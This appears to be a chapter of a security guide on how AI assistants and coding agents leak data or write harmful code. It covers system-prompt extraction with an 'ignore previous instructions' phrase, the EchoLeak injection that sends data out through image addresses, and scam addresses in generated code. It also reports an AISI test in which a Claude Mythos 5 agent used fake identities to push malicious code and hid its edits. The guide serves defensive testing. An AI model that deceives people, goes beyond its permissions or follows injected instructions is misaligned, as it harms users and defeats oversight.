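A model that outputs a secret may have predicted it without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from the training data, it produced the exact next ten tokens 7.54% of the time. For comparable passages outside the training data, the rate was 1.84%. Prediction alone would therefore account for about 24% of the apparent extractions.

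They also examined a method that searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a given quotation. It succeeded with a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the developers had trained the model. The method's success is therefore not evidence that the model memorised the Gretzky line, although it may well have.

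A firm that fine-tunes a model can avoid this problem by planting invented secrets in the training data. Suppose the retailer wants to train a model on past support conversations. It writes 1,019 invented customer records in the same format, each with a random eight-digit reference number. It adds 20 of them, chosen at random, to the training data and keeps the other 999 out. After training, it gives the model the beginning of each record and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct number. The chance of guessing a number is one in 100 million, so reproducing even one planted number exactly would be strong evidence of memorisation.

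The withheld records also let the tester detect weaker memorisation. For each planted record, the tester counts how many of the N withheld records the model gave a probability at least as high, adds one and divides by N + 1. If none of the 999 did, the result is 1/1,000. This is the p-value that Cooper and colleagues use, and it limits how often the tester would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised a similar record it was never trained on. With only 19 withheld records, the lowest possible value would be 5%, which is too weak to be of much use when testing 20 planted records.

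The retailer should put some of the strings into the training data once and others ten times, because real data contains duplicates. If only the repeated strings come back, removing duplicates before training may be enough. Recovering no strings is weaker evidence than recovering some, because a different prompt might still bring them out. Many rented models don't report token probabilities, so their testers can only sample answers and count matches.

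### System prompts

Getting a model to reveal a secret in its context is much easier than extracting one from its weights. When Cooper and colleagues gave an OLMo model passages to repeat, it copied them at the same rate whether or not they were in its training data. The system prompt is in the context of every conversation, so it is always available to copy.

In February 2023 a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, told Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and write out the text above. It revealed its system prompt, the standing rules it had been given, along with its internal code name, Sydney. Since then, users have routinely extracted system prompts from other products. A provider can train its model to refuse such requests, and a deployer can block replies that contain the prompt's exact wording, but a user can try to get around these defenses by asking for a translation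 or for one rule at a time.

The retailer should write its system prompt on the assumption that customers will read it. The prompt should not contain passwords, keys or less obvious secrets, such as an unpublished discount code or an instruction to accept returns under $50 without a photo, which a dishonest customer could exploit repeatedly. The photo rule should be in the payment software, where reading the prompt won't reveal it.

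A tester can put a random string in the system prompt and see which requests make the model reveal it. The string also helps distinguish real leaks from invented ones, because a model pressed for its instructions may make some up. Failing to extract the prompt doesn't make it a safe place for secrets. It is more useful to give the prompt to a colleague playing a fraudster or a hostile journalist and ask what they could do with it.

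### Documents that the assistant should not use

Retrieval can also put one person's documents into another person's conversation. Many systems search with the assistant's own account, which can open far more documents than any single user can. If the software relies on the model to withhold documents the user isn't allowed to see, there is no other safeguard. It is safer to search with the user's own permissions, so that documents the user can't open never reach the model's context.

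A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat shows that even a system designed around users' access rights can retrieve material it should exclude. Copilot Chat uses a firm's email and files to answer questions. Firms can label emails as confidential and set data loss prevention policies meant to keep labelled material away from Copilot. In early 2026, Copilot summarised labelled emails despite these policies.

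According to the technology news site The Stack, Microsoft first logged the problem on 3 February. Within three hours it had identified an error in its code and begun to deploy a fix. A week later it dated the problem to 21 January, so Copilot had been processing the emails for almost two weeks when Microsoft logged the bug. It's unclear whether 21 January was when a faulty update went out or when the first complaint came in. Few people noticed the alert until BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported it about two weeks after it appeared. The alert was mildly worded, describing Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages". A later notice, which Windows Central quotes, did mention the confidential labels. On 18 February Microsoft was contacting some of the affected users, and on 19 February it was still waiting for the fix to reach the remaining systems.

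The fault affected emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders, but not their inboxes. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably included the rest of their threads, and so other people's emails. Microsoft replied that the fault had given nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls had remained intact, but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails.

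The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident database, goes further and says the fault led to privacy breaches. The published details support Microsoft on the narrower question of who could see the emails. They were in the user's own folders, and there is no public example of Copilot showing them to someone else. But a firm that blocks Copilot from reading an email usually wants to do more than control who can open it. An employee may paste a summary into a shared report without realising it came from a confidential message. Once the email is in Copilot's context, an attacker could also try to steal it with an injected instruction. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations.

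Tony Redmond, an independent specialist in Microsoft's office software, told The Stack that the labels and policies were sound but a bug had stopped them from working. Even customers who had set everything up correctly were unprotected, and they could only have discovered the failure on their own by testing the policy.

### A test with 2,000 probes

Suppose the retailer opens its assistant to its own staff and adds internal documents. To test the permissions, it creates 40 marker records, ten of each of four kinds. Each record contains an invented detail that appears nowhere else, such as an instruction to leave a parcel with the beekeeper at number 9. The tester then signs in under each of five roles and asks about every record in ten different ways, which makes 5 × 40 × 10 = 2,000 probes. The table shows what should happen.

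| Role | Customer A's orders | Customer B's orders | Support team's notes | Individual salaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visitor who has not signed in | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Customer A | Answer | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Customer B | Withhold | Answer | Withhold | Withhold |
| Support worker | Answer | Answer | Answer | Withhold |
| Manager | Answer | Answer | Answer | Withhold |

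Each cell stands for 100 probes. The assistant should withhold the record in 12 cells, or 1,200 probes. It should provide the record in the other 800, which are included because an assistant that refused everything would never leak but would be useless. The manager's last cell reproduces the Copilot problem, since she may open the salary files herself but the firm has decided that the assistant must not use them.

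The ten phrasings should include a direct request, a request for a summary that would include the record, a request in another language and a false claim of authority. Each probe should start a new conversation, because an earlier answer may affect a later one. Software can search the replies for the exact markers, but a person or a second model should also look for paraphrases.

The tester should search the logged context as well as the replies. If the context contains a record the customer isn't allowed to see, the permission check failed, even if the model didn't reveal the record in its reply. A differently worded question may get the model to reveal it.

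If none of the 1,200 forbidden probes produces a leak, the rule of three puts the leak rate below 0.25%, assuming the probes are independent. Ten phrasings of a question about the same record are not independent, and counting the 120 combinations of role and record instead raises the bound to 2.5%. Even that bound is too low, because the probes test only 12 permission rules, and a broken rule would probably expose all ten records tested under it. For the same reason, 30 leaks spread across all 12 rules would suggest that the model occasionally reveals forbidden information, while 30 leaks under a single rule would suggest that the rule is broken and that one change could fix it.

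The marker records all have the correct permissions because the tester has just set them, but real documents often have the wrong ones. Somebody may have shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company in 2019, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where to look, but an assistant that searches everything will find it. The retailer therefore also needs to check the permissions on a sample of its real files. It should also repeat the 2,000 probes after every update by the provider.

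### A salary from two payroll totals

The assistant can pass all 2,000 probes and still reveal a salary, because each probe tests only one answer at a time. Suppose managers may ask for a department's total payroll but not for any individual's pay. In March the total for 15 people is $1,240,000 a year. In April, after one person joins and nothing else changes, it is $1,327,000, so a manager who has both totals can work out that the new employee earns $87,000.

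Both answers were permitted, and nobody manipulated the model. A rule that totals must cover at least ten people wouldn't have prevented the disclosure, because both totals did. An agent could also do the subtraction for the manager. If she asks how payroll has changed since March and who has joined the department, it may run both queries and combine the results without detecting that it has disclosed a salary.

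Rounding helps somewhat. If the software rounded both totals to the nearest $50,000, the manager would see $1,250,000 and $1,350,000 and could conclude only that the salary was between $50,000 and $150,000. Adding a random amount to each total would also obscure the salary, but the software must store each altered total and reuse it. If it draws a new random amount each time, the manager can ask 100 times and average the answers to get a much closer estimate of the salary.

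To test for combination leaks, the retailer can add a fictitious employee with an unusual salary to a copy of the payroll data. A tester with an ordinary manager's account then spends an hour trying to work out the salary, using only questions that the assistant is allowed to answer. This is slower than running a script, and an hour without success proves little, but it can uncover combinations that a list of forbidden records will miss.

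### Theft through an injected instruction

When an attacker uses prompt injection to steal data, the tester has to watch where the data goes. The standard example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. The attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions to an employee, who doesn't need to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, retrieval puts the email into the context along with internal documents. The instructions lead the model to put sensitive material into the address of an image, and the request for that image sends the data out, as in the Copilot Cowork attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had found no affected customers.

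Microsoft allowed browsers to load images only from approved sites, but the attackers could route their request through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the approved list. The 2026 attack on Claude Cowork exploited the same weakness by sending data out through Anthropic's own file service. A list of trusted addresses therefore protects data only if none of those addresses gives an attacker access to it.

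To run its own test, the retailer can create a decoy customer record, email the assistant instructions to forward the record, and set up a server that logs anything it receives. The tester should check outgoing email, web requests and images in replies. The assistant fails if the decoy data leaves in any form. An attacker can tell the model to encode the data first, so searching for the exact text isn't enough.

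### Data that staff and agents send outside

Employees can also leak data through AI tools that the firm doesn't run. The writer Brian Colwell recounts on his website that staff at Samsung and Amazon accidentally gave company secrets to ChatGPT in 2023. Once someone pastes text into an outside tool, the firm depends on that tool's storage, settings and staff to protect it.

Some chatbot conversations end up in public. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats, some with medical and psychological questions. In 2026 users found at least 200 shared Claude conversations in Google's results, some containing personal information, according to the title of TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*. An employee who sends a colleague a public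 link to a chat may not realise that a search engine might find it.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published for the security company Dragos, provides the best evidence on what happens to prompts after they are sent. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to outside AI services. The prompts contained unique web links and credentials, and Dragos watched for anyone who used them. Because each secret went to only one service, any use showed which service had leaked it.

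The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three companies that run AI models for others, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and in some cases they tried the keys in them within hours. They also had keys from requests that the company had rejected before a model ran, so they must have been copying traffic as it arrived. Some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the service from storing prompts but did not stop the attackers from copying them on the way in.

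Prompts can also be exposed without a break-in. Dragos put secret links in prompts it sent to an unnamed Chinese AI lab's models. The lab opened the links from more than half of these prompts, including about two-thirds of those with instructions not to collect or retain data. This also happened when Dragos reached the models through American hosting companies. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai within two minutes. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, responded by dropping three of them and removing the zero-retention label from 125 of its connections. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

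This method rarely raises a false alarm, since nobody can guess a random link. It misses thieves who copy a prompt but never try the link, so copying at these services is at least as common as Dragos found. The rates don't apply to a retailer that rents a model directly from a large provider, because much of the trouble involved resellers and cut-price sellers. The retailer can run a small version of the test on its own supplier by putting unique links and worthless keys into a few hundred test conversations.

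Coding agents can also leak secrets without being malicious or under attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes an assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. To find one setting, it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. The article's headline also mentions access tokens for a personnel system and ten sessions in which the assistant read entire configuration files.

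Whatever the agent reads goes into its context, so whoever runs the model receives it, and it often ends up in the logs too. The agent may also write a password into the code so that the program will run, and a developer may then commit the code, saving it to the project's shared history. Deleting the password afterwards doesn't help much because the history keeps the old version, so the firm has to cancel the password and issue a new one. Credential leaks can be large. Colwell reports that in 2023, more than 1,600 exposed tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, compromised accounts at 723 organisations.

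The retailer can test its coding agent by leaving decoy keys in the environment variables and configuration files on a test machine. It then gives the agent ordinary tasks, some with a necessary file missing, and searches the agent's context, commits and outgoing traffic for the decoys. In daily use, a scanner should check each commit for keys before it leaves the developer's machine. Giving keys short lifetimes and narrow permissions limits the damage when the scanner misses one.

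### An open storage bucket at an AI company

Some leaks at AI companies don't involve a model. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, which gives customers access to models from several providers, had left 17.6 million files in a storage area that anyone on the internet could open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) says the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. The logs included conversations from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. 302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews's researchers contacted the company. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the data.

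No prompt caused this exposure, and prompting would not have revealed it. A buyer cannot use it to judge how well Claude or Gemini protects sensitive information, although 302.ai offered access to both. If the manufacturer were assessing its chatbot, it should leave the incident out of the model's leak rate but count it in its own overall risk, since its customers would care very little whether their messages leaked through a language model or a storage setting.

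The developers of the app Chat & Ask AI made a similar mistake. They misconfigured its database, which let a researcher access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to the technology news site 404 Media. In 2024 the security firm Legit Security also found hundreds of openly accessible model servers and vector databases, which store documents so that software can search them by meaning. The OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) lists emails, financial records and access keys among the exposed material.

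The retailer should list every place that holds a copy of its assistant's conversations, including suppliers' logs and backups, and find out how long each copy stays there. It should try to open the copies it controls from an outside computer without a password. For the others, it has to rely on contracts, outside audits and its planted links, none of which would necessarily have caught the mistake at 302.ai. The surest protection is to send suppliers less data.

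### A leak or a hallucination

It can be hard to tell whether a system has revealed a secret or made one up. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on internal posts at Meta about its consumer agent, Muse. According to the posts, Muse had sent users chats that seemed meant for other people, and some employees worried that it was mixing up conversations between accounts. It had also given users made-up information about purchases. A model that makes up purchases can also make up conversations, so a strange chat on a user's screen isn't enough to show that a real person wrote it.

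TechSpot's *Google's AI somehow knew a game secret* raises the same doubt. It describes a game developer who thought Google's AI was giving a player details from a private Google document. The AI could have had access to the document, found the details online, or guessed them, since many games have similar secrets. A matching answer is stronger evidence of a leak if the secret is arbitrary, like a random number, than if it's a twist a game designer would naturally choose.

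Suppose one of the retailer's customers complains that the assistant quoted someone else's order number. If the firm has issued two million of the 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, an invented number will match a real order 2% of the time, which is far too often for a match to prove a leak. If the reply also gave the correct surname for that order, and the model had a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing it, the probability of both matching by chance drops to one in 50,000. But an assistant that invented 50,000 number-and-surname pairs would still produce about one match by chance on average, so the investigator needs to know how often it invents them.

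The logs usually provide better evidence. If the other customer's record was in the context, the assistant leaked it. If the record wasn't there, the investigator should look for a mix-up between sessions in the surrounding software and find out whether anyone trained the model on the firm's orders. If the order doesn't exist, the assistant almost certainly made it up. In that case the firm has no data breach, but its assistant gives customers false information, and a customer believes the firm is careless with private data.

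## Harmful code written in answer to ordinary requests

The retailer's 100 developers mostly give their coding agent routine requests, and on most days nobody is trying to hijack it, but the code it writes can still do harm. The code may contain the address of a website run by thieves, or try to install a package whose name the agent made up. It may also work as intended but have a security flaw that an attacker finds later. A check that catches one of these problems will usually miss the others.

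### Scam addresses learned from the web

In November 2024 a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 by running code it had written for him. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba et al., 2026) reconstructs the conversation. He asked for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token, and ChatGPT's first versions were harmless. Then he told it to buy from pump.fun, a legitimate trading platform that has no official interface for other people's programs. ChatGPT's next script sent the private key to his wallet, which is all a thief needs to spend the money, to an address that posed as such an interface. The script had syntax errors, so he debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds before it ran. Within 30 minutes of running it, he had lost everything in the wallet.

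Thieves had spread documentation for the fake interface across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers use. A model trained on such pages can produce the address when someone describes the task. A search engine can drop a scam site from its results, but a model keeps what it learned until somebody retrains it. The thieves could have caused this loss while trying only to fool human readers, though attackers can also poison training data deliberately.

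To find out how common the problem is, Chen and colleagues started with two public blocklists of scam sites and kept the 28,570 pages that were still online and readable. Three language models read the text of these pages and wrote about 265,000 programming requests that the content might help to answer. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for the requests. Software extracted the web addresses from the code and submitted them to three detection services. The researchers counted a program as malicious if any service flagged an address in it. Three of them then read the requests behind the malicious programs and kept those a developer might plausibly make, settling disagreements by majority vote.

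On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to write malicious code, and gave them to seven models released in 2025. The table shows results for four of these seven, and the other three produced malicious code for 43% to 46% of the requests.

| Model | Malicious code, share of all requests | Requests refused | Malicious code, share of completed requests |
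| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Gemini's lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from refusing. When it did write code, the code was malicious almost as often.

Neither the 4.24% figure nor the range from 12.9% to 47.3% measures the rate for a developer's everyday requests. The 4.24% figure comes from requests that a model wrote after reading a scam site, so they all concerned something that a fraudster had already built a page about. An everyday request, such as one for help with a date format, is unlikely to lead a model to produce a scam address. The range comes from a more extreme set, containing only the requests on which all four earlier models had failed, about half a percent of the total. Chen and colleagues call these results stress-test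 rates. When they ran GPT-4o on these requests again, it produced malicious addresses for 50% of them, down from 100% during selection.

The later models' failures are still informative because several companies trained these models, mostly a year or so after the first four, and they produced scam addresses for the same requests. A quarter of the requests named a scam address, but excluding those hardly changes the range, which becomes 13.8% to 48.8%. The count covers only malicious addresses, so it would miss other kinds of malicious code.

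General-purpose safety filters barely help, since a scam address looks much like any other. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Giving GPT-4o a search tool and telling it to check every address reduced its rate of malicious programs from 50% to 29%. The detection services did far better, but only because the experiment defined a malicious address as one that they flagged, and they can't catch a scam that nobody has reported.

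To estimate its own rate, the retailer should collect a few hundred real requests from its developers, have the agent answer each one several times, and look up every address in the code. Many of the requests should involve an outside service with no official interface, such as a small courier's parcel tracking, because fraudsters can offer their own interface, as they did for pump.fun.

### Packages that do not exist

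Most software relies on packages, ready-made code that a program downloads by name from a public registry. Because a model predicts plausible text, it will sometimes produce a package name that nobody has registered. Anyone can usually register a name, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent, upload malicious code under one of them and wait for someone to install it.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) reports the first large measurement of how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the packages against lists of real ones. At least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. An attacker could not register them all but would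 not need to, because the same names recur. When the researchers repeated requests that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people install such packages. He registered an empty package under a name that models kept recommending, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

The models in Spracklen's study date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Agents also differ from those chatbots because they can install packages themselves. If nobody has registered an invented package name, the installation fails, and the agent tends to correct the mistake by looking for another package. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error to alert it to the mistake.

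For the same reason, testing only the finished code will undercount invented package names. The retailer should log every package name that the agent tries to install, including failed attempts, and repeat each task several times. An attacker could profit from registering a name that fails repeatedly. The tester should check how old each package is and who else uses it, as well as whether it exists, because an attacker's package would also exist.

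### Working code with security holes

Code with no scam addresses or invented packages can still let an attacker in. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running Kimi K3 that had to rebuild a file-import feature. The agent wrote 207 lines, tested them and fixed a bug it found. The feature passed all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. The agent had read the uploaded files with a library's default function, which lets a malicious file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Agents running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe version of the function and passed both sets of tests.

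Wu and colleagues built the benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they removed the flawed code and asked an agent to write a replacement from a description that said what the code should do but didn't mention security. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of a project, for a total of 450 tasks. The security tests replayed a working attack against the finished program.

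Six agents from mid-2026 produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks, the highest share, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 24.7%. The agents did best at routine precautions, such as checking that data fits into the memory set aside for it, where 34% of attempts were both working and secure. They almost never worked out which data a reply should withhold (0.7%) or which addresses a server should refuse to contact (2.4%). These two groups are small, with eight and seven vulnerabilities, but the first should worry a retailer whose code handles customer records. Which data to withhold depends on who will use the program and what they may see, and a developer may never have written that down.

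Other benchmarks found the same gap between working and secure code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, summarises two of them. In BaxBench, models wrote the server side of web applications, and researchers successfully attacked about half of the working programs. In SecureVibeBench, which recreates situations where human developers introduced vulnerabilities, even the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third benchmark, SusVibes, with 186 requests for features that human programmers had once implemented insecurely. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 57% of them and secure solutions for 11.8%.

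Asking for secure code helps some models a lot. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities, and the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts that produced working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share rose by only one percentage point. In Zhao's earlier experiments, even hints about the particular vulnerability did not solve the problem. The sentence is easy to add, so the retailer should put it in the agent's standing instructions, but most of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts still failed with it.

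### Reading the percentages

These benchmarks estimate how often an agent writes insecure code when a task gives it the opportunity, so they do not show that three-quarters of its everyday code is insecure. Every task requires code that somebody once got badly wrong. Wu and colleagues also ranked the publicly catalogued vulnerabilities by difficulty and favoured those with large fixes in large projects. Most changes to an online shop, such as moving a button, offer no comparable opportunity for a mistake. A firm has to work out for itself how often its own tasks do.

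The choice of requests also explains the high figure in *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), which reports that 55.8% of 3,500 programs written by seven models were vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux gave each model 500 requests, 100 in each of five areas where security mistakes are common. The rates ranged from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic, and 55.8% is the average of the five. Without the two areas that deal with arithmetic and memory allocation, the average would have been 42%. A retailer would learn more from the rates for the kinds of code it writes, such as the 56% for handling users' input.

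Blain and Noiseux's method also deserves some caution because they founded the company whose tool did the analysis. The tool looks for suspicious code, turns the possible mistake into a formula and passes it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Suppose a program stores n four-byte numbers and calculates the memory it needs as 4n. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap round to zero at 2^32, so if n is 2^30 + 1, then 4n is 2^32 + 4, which wraps round to 4. The program reserves four bytes for more than a billion numbers and then writes far past the end of that memory.

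The Z3 solver found values that break a calculation in 1,055 programs, or 30% of the total. The other vulnerable programs only matched a suspicious pattern. Z3's proofs don't show that an outsider could supply those values. They also assume 32-bit arithmetic, and the same calculations would often not wrap around on most servers, which are 64-bit. Still, Blain and Noiseux built test programs around seven of the flaws and triggered six.

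The age of the models matters as much as the choice of requests. *Broken by Default* appeared in April 2026 but tested GPT-4o and other older or smaller models. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 and other tools of that generation. Even Claude Fable 5, the best model in Wu's benchmark, has had two successors.

In October 2026, Kadam reported tests of thirteen current models in which security improved with general capability. On SusVibes, though, the leading agents still wrote working but insecure code for about 40% of tasks, compared with about 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet in 2025 (the share of working solutions minus the share of secure ones). The share of insecure code alone can hide a large improvement, because newer agents probably complete many more of the tasks. If an agent completes 85% of all tasks, 40% insecurely and 45% securely,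 its share of secure solutions is almost four times that of Claude 4 Sonnet.

### What scanners miss

Firms often rely on scanners, programs that search code for known kinds of mistakes without running it. In *Broken by Default*, two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged only 7.6% of an earlier set of 250 programs, while the researchers' own tool flagged 65%. The paper's summary gives 7.6% as the combined result for six scanners, but that figure doesn't include the other four. Three of those examined only the 87 programs written in C and flagged four. The last, CodeQL, examined only the 90 programs with a flaw that Z3 had proved, and flagged none.

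Together, the scanners flagged two of those 90, both for a different problem in the same code. Part of this gap comes from different standards for what to report. Z3 needs only a number that breaks the arithmetic, while CodeQL looks for a path by which an outsider's data could reach the weak point. CodeQL's approach produces fewer warnings about flaws that nobody can exploit, but it will miss a flaw if it can't trace the path.

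A scanner may miss a weakness because it has no check for it. Morkonda and colleagues wanted to count twelve types of weakness, but the scanner CodeQL found no instance of six of them. It had no suitable query for three of those six, so it could not have detected them. The researchers asked GPT-4o to look for all six types instead. A firm should compare its scanner's list of checks with the weaknesses it fears most before it relies on a clean report.

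### When two checks miss the same flaws

Suppose the retailer's agent makes 1,000 changes in a month, 75 of which give it a chance to make a serious mistake. If it makes the mistake in two-thirds of those, 50 changes have a serious flaw. A scanner catches 60% of the flaws, or 30, which leaves 20. A reviewer then catches half of those, and 10 reach the live shop.

The number of flaws left is 50 × P(scanner misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the scanner missed). With the figures above, that is 50 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10. The last factor is easy to get wrong because a firm may know that its reviewer catches half of all flaws, but not what share the reviewer catches of those the scanner missed. The two shares are equal only if the flaws the scanner misses are no harder for the reviewer to catch than the others. In each row of this table, the reviewer catches 25 of the 50 flaws.

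| How far the checks overlap | Reviewer's catches among the 30 the scanner found | Reviewer's catches among the 20 it missed | Flaws left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No more than chance | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Partly | 21 | 4 | 16 |
| Completely | 25 | 0 | 20 |

In the last row, the firm pays for a second check that adds no benefit. Two checks with opposite strengths could leave fewer than 10 flaws, but the evidence suggests that AI reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

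*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability into a widely used project such as Firefox. The models found between 32.5% (MiniMax M3) and 78.1% (Grok 4.6) of the vulnerabilities. All eight missed the same 23, whereas the expected number would have been 0.05 if their misses had been independent. Some vulnerabilities may be very hard to see, or the models may share gaps from similar training. Some of the 23 may also be grading errors, since an AI judge decided whether each report had identified the right flaw.

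Pairs of related models overlap even more in what they miss. GPT-5.6 Sol found 56% of all the vulnerabilities, but as a second reviewer after its successor, GPT-6 Sol, it would have caught only four of the 63 (6%) that GPT-6 Sol had missed.

In 68% of the cases where a reviewing model missed the flaw, it reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. A developer who fixed the reported problem could have left the real vulnerability in place. After the researchers repaired the original flaws, Claude Opus 5.5 still reported at least one problem in 85% of the code changes. Some of these problems may have been real, but a developer who gets a warning about almost every change may stop reading the warnings.

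The number of problems an AI reviewer reports can also depend on its instructions. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked Claude Code to review nine scripts and list at most five security problems in each. It listed 45, the maximum. Because every script reached the cap, the raw counts for ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini could hardly have differed, though Kahn and Hastings take the similar totals as a sign that no model wrote more secure code than the others.

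The retailer can measure its own overlap by planting 50 known flaws in a copy of its code and mixing in some sound changes. It should give everything to the scanner and the reviewer separately, then count the flaws both missed and the false alarms each raised on the sound changes. If the two checks miss many of the same flaws, a better scanner may help less than a check that works differently, such as replaying attacks against the running program as Wu and colleagues did.

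### An agent that attacked a real project

An agent can also decide on its own to take a harmful action to complete its task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

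AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 actions against real people or organisations across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

Nine in 43 is 21%, but nobody should expect a rate like that in an ordinary deployment. The agents had been told to break into something, and AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the intended limits. AISI accepts that these choices partly enabled the behaviour, but adds that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

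It is hard to excuse the model's behaviour on the grounds that it took everything for a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October, recreated the situation safely. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but the justifications it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where its answer to a direct question was that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

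Anthropic's separate investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), gives the same count of nine runs in 43. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised the test, in which case their good behaviour might not carry over to real work.

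*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The search covered all sorts of tests and training runs, and an agent with no internet access can't attack an outside system, so these figures shouldn't be read as a rate of four in 481 million.

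The retailer's developers give their agent some tasks that it can't complete within its permissions, though they don't ask it to break into networks. The retailer can test how the agent handles such tasks on an isolated copy of its systems. For example, it can ask the agent to fix a fault caused by another team's code, and leave a working key to that code on the machine. The agent passes if it reports the obstacle and stops, but if it uses the key, it has gone beyond its task, even if the fix is good. The tester should judge the agent by its logged actions and give little weight to its explanation, since Mythos 5 could produce a justification for attacking a stranger.

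## Malicious code planted by attackers through the system

Attackers can also make a coding agent write or run code they have chosen. They can do this when the provider trains the model, when the agent reads a project's files or installs packages and plugins, and when developers install or update the agent itself. Some of these attacks use text to mislead the model. Others replace the software around it, so the model's resistance to manipulation gives no protection.

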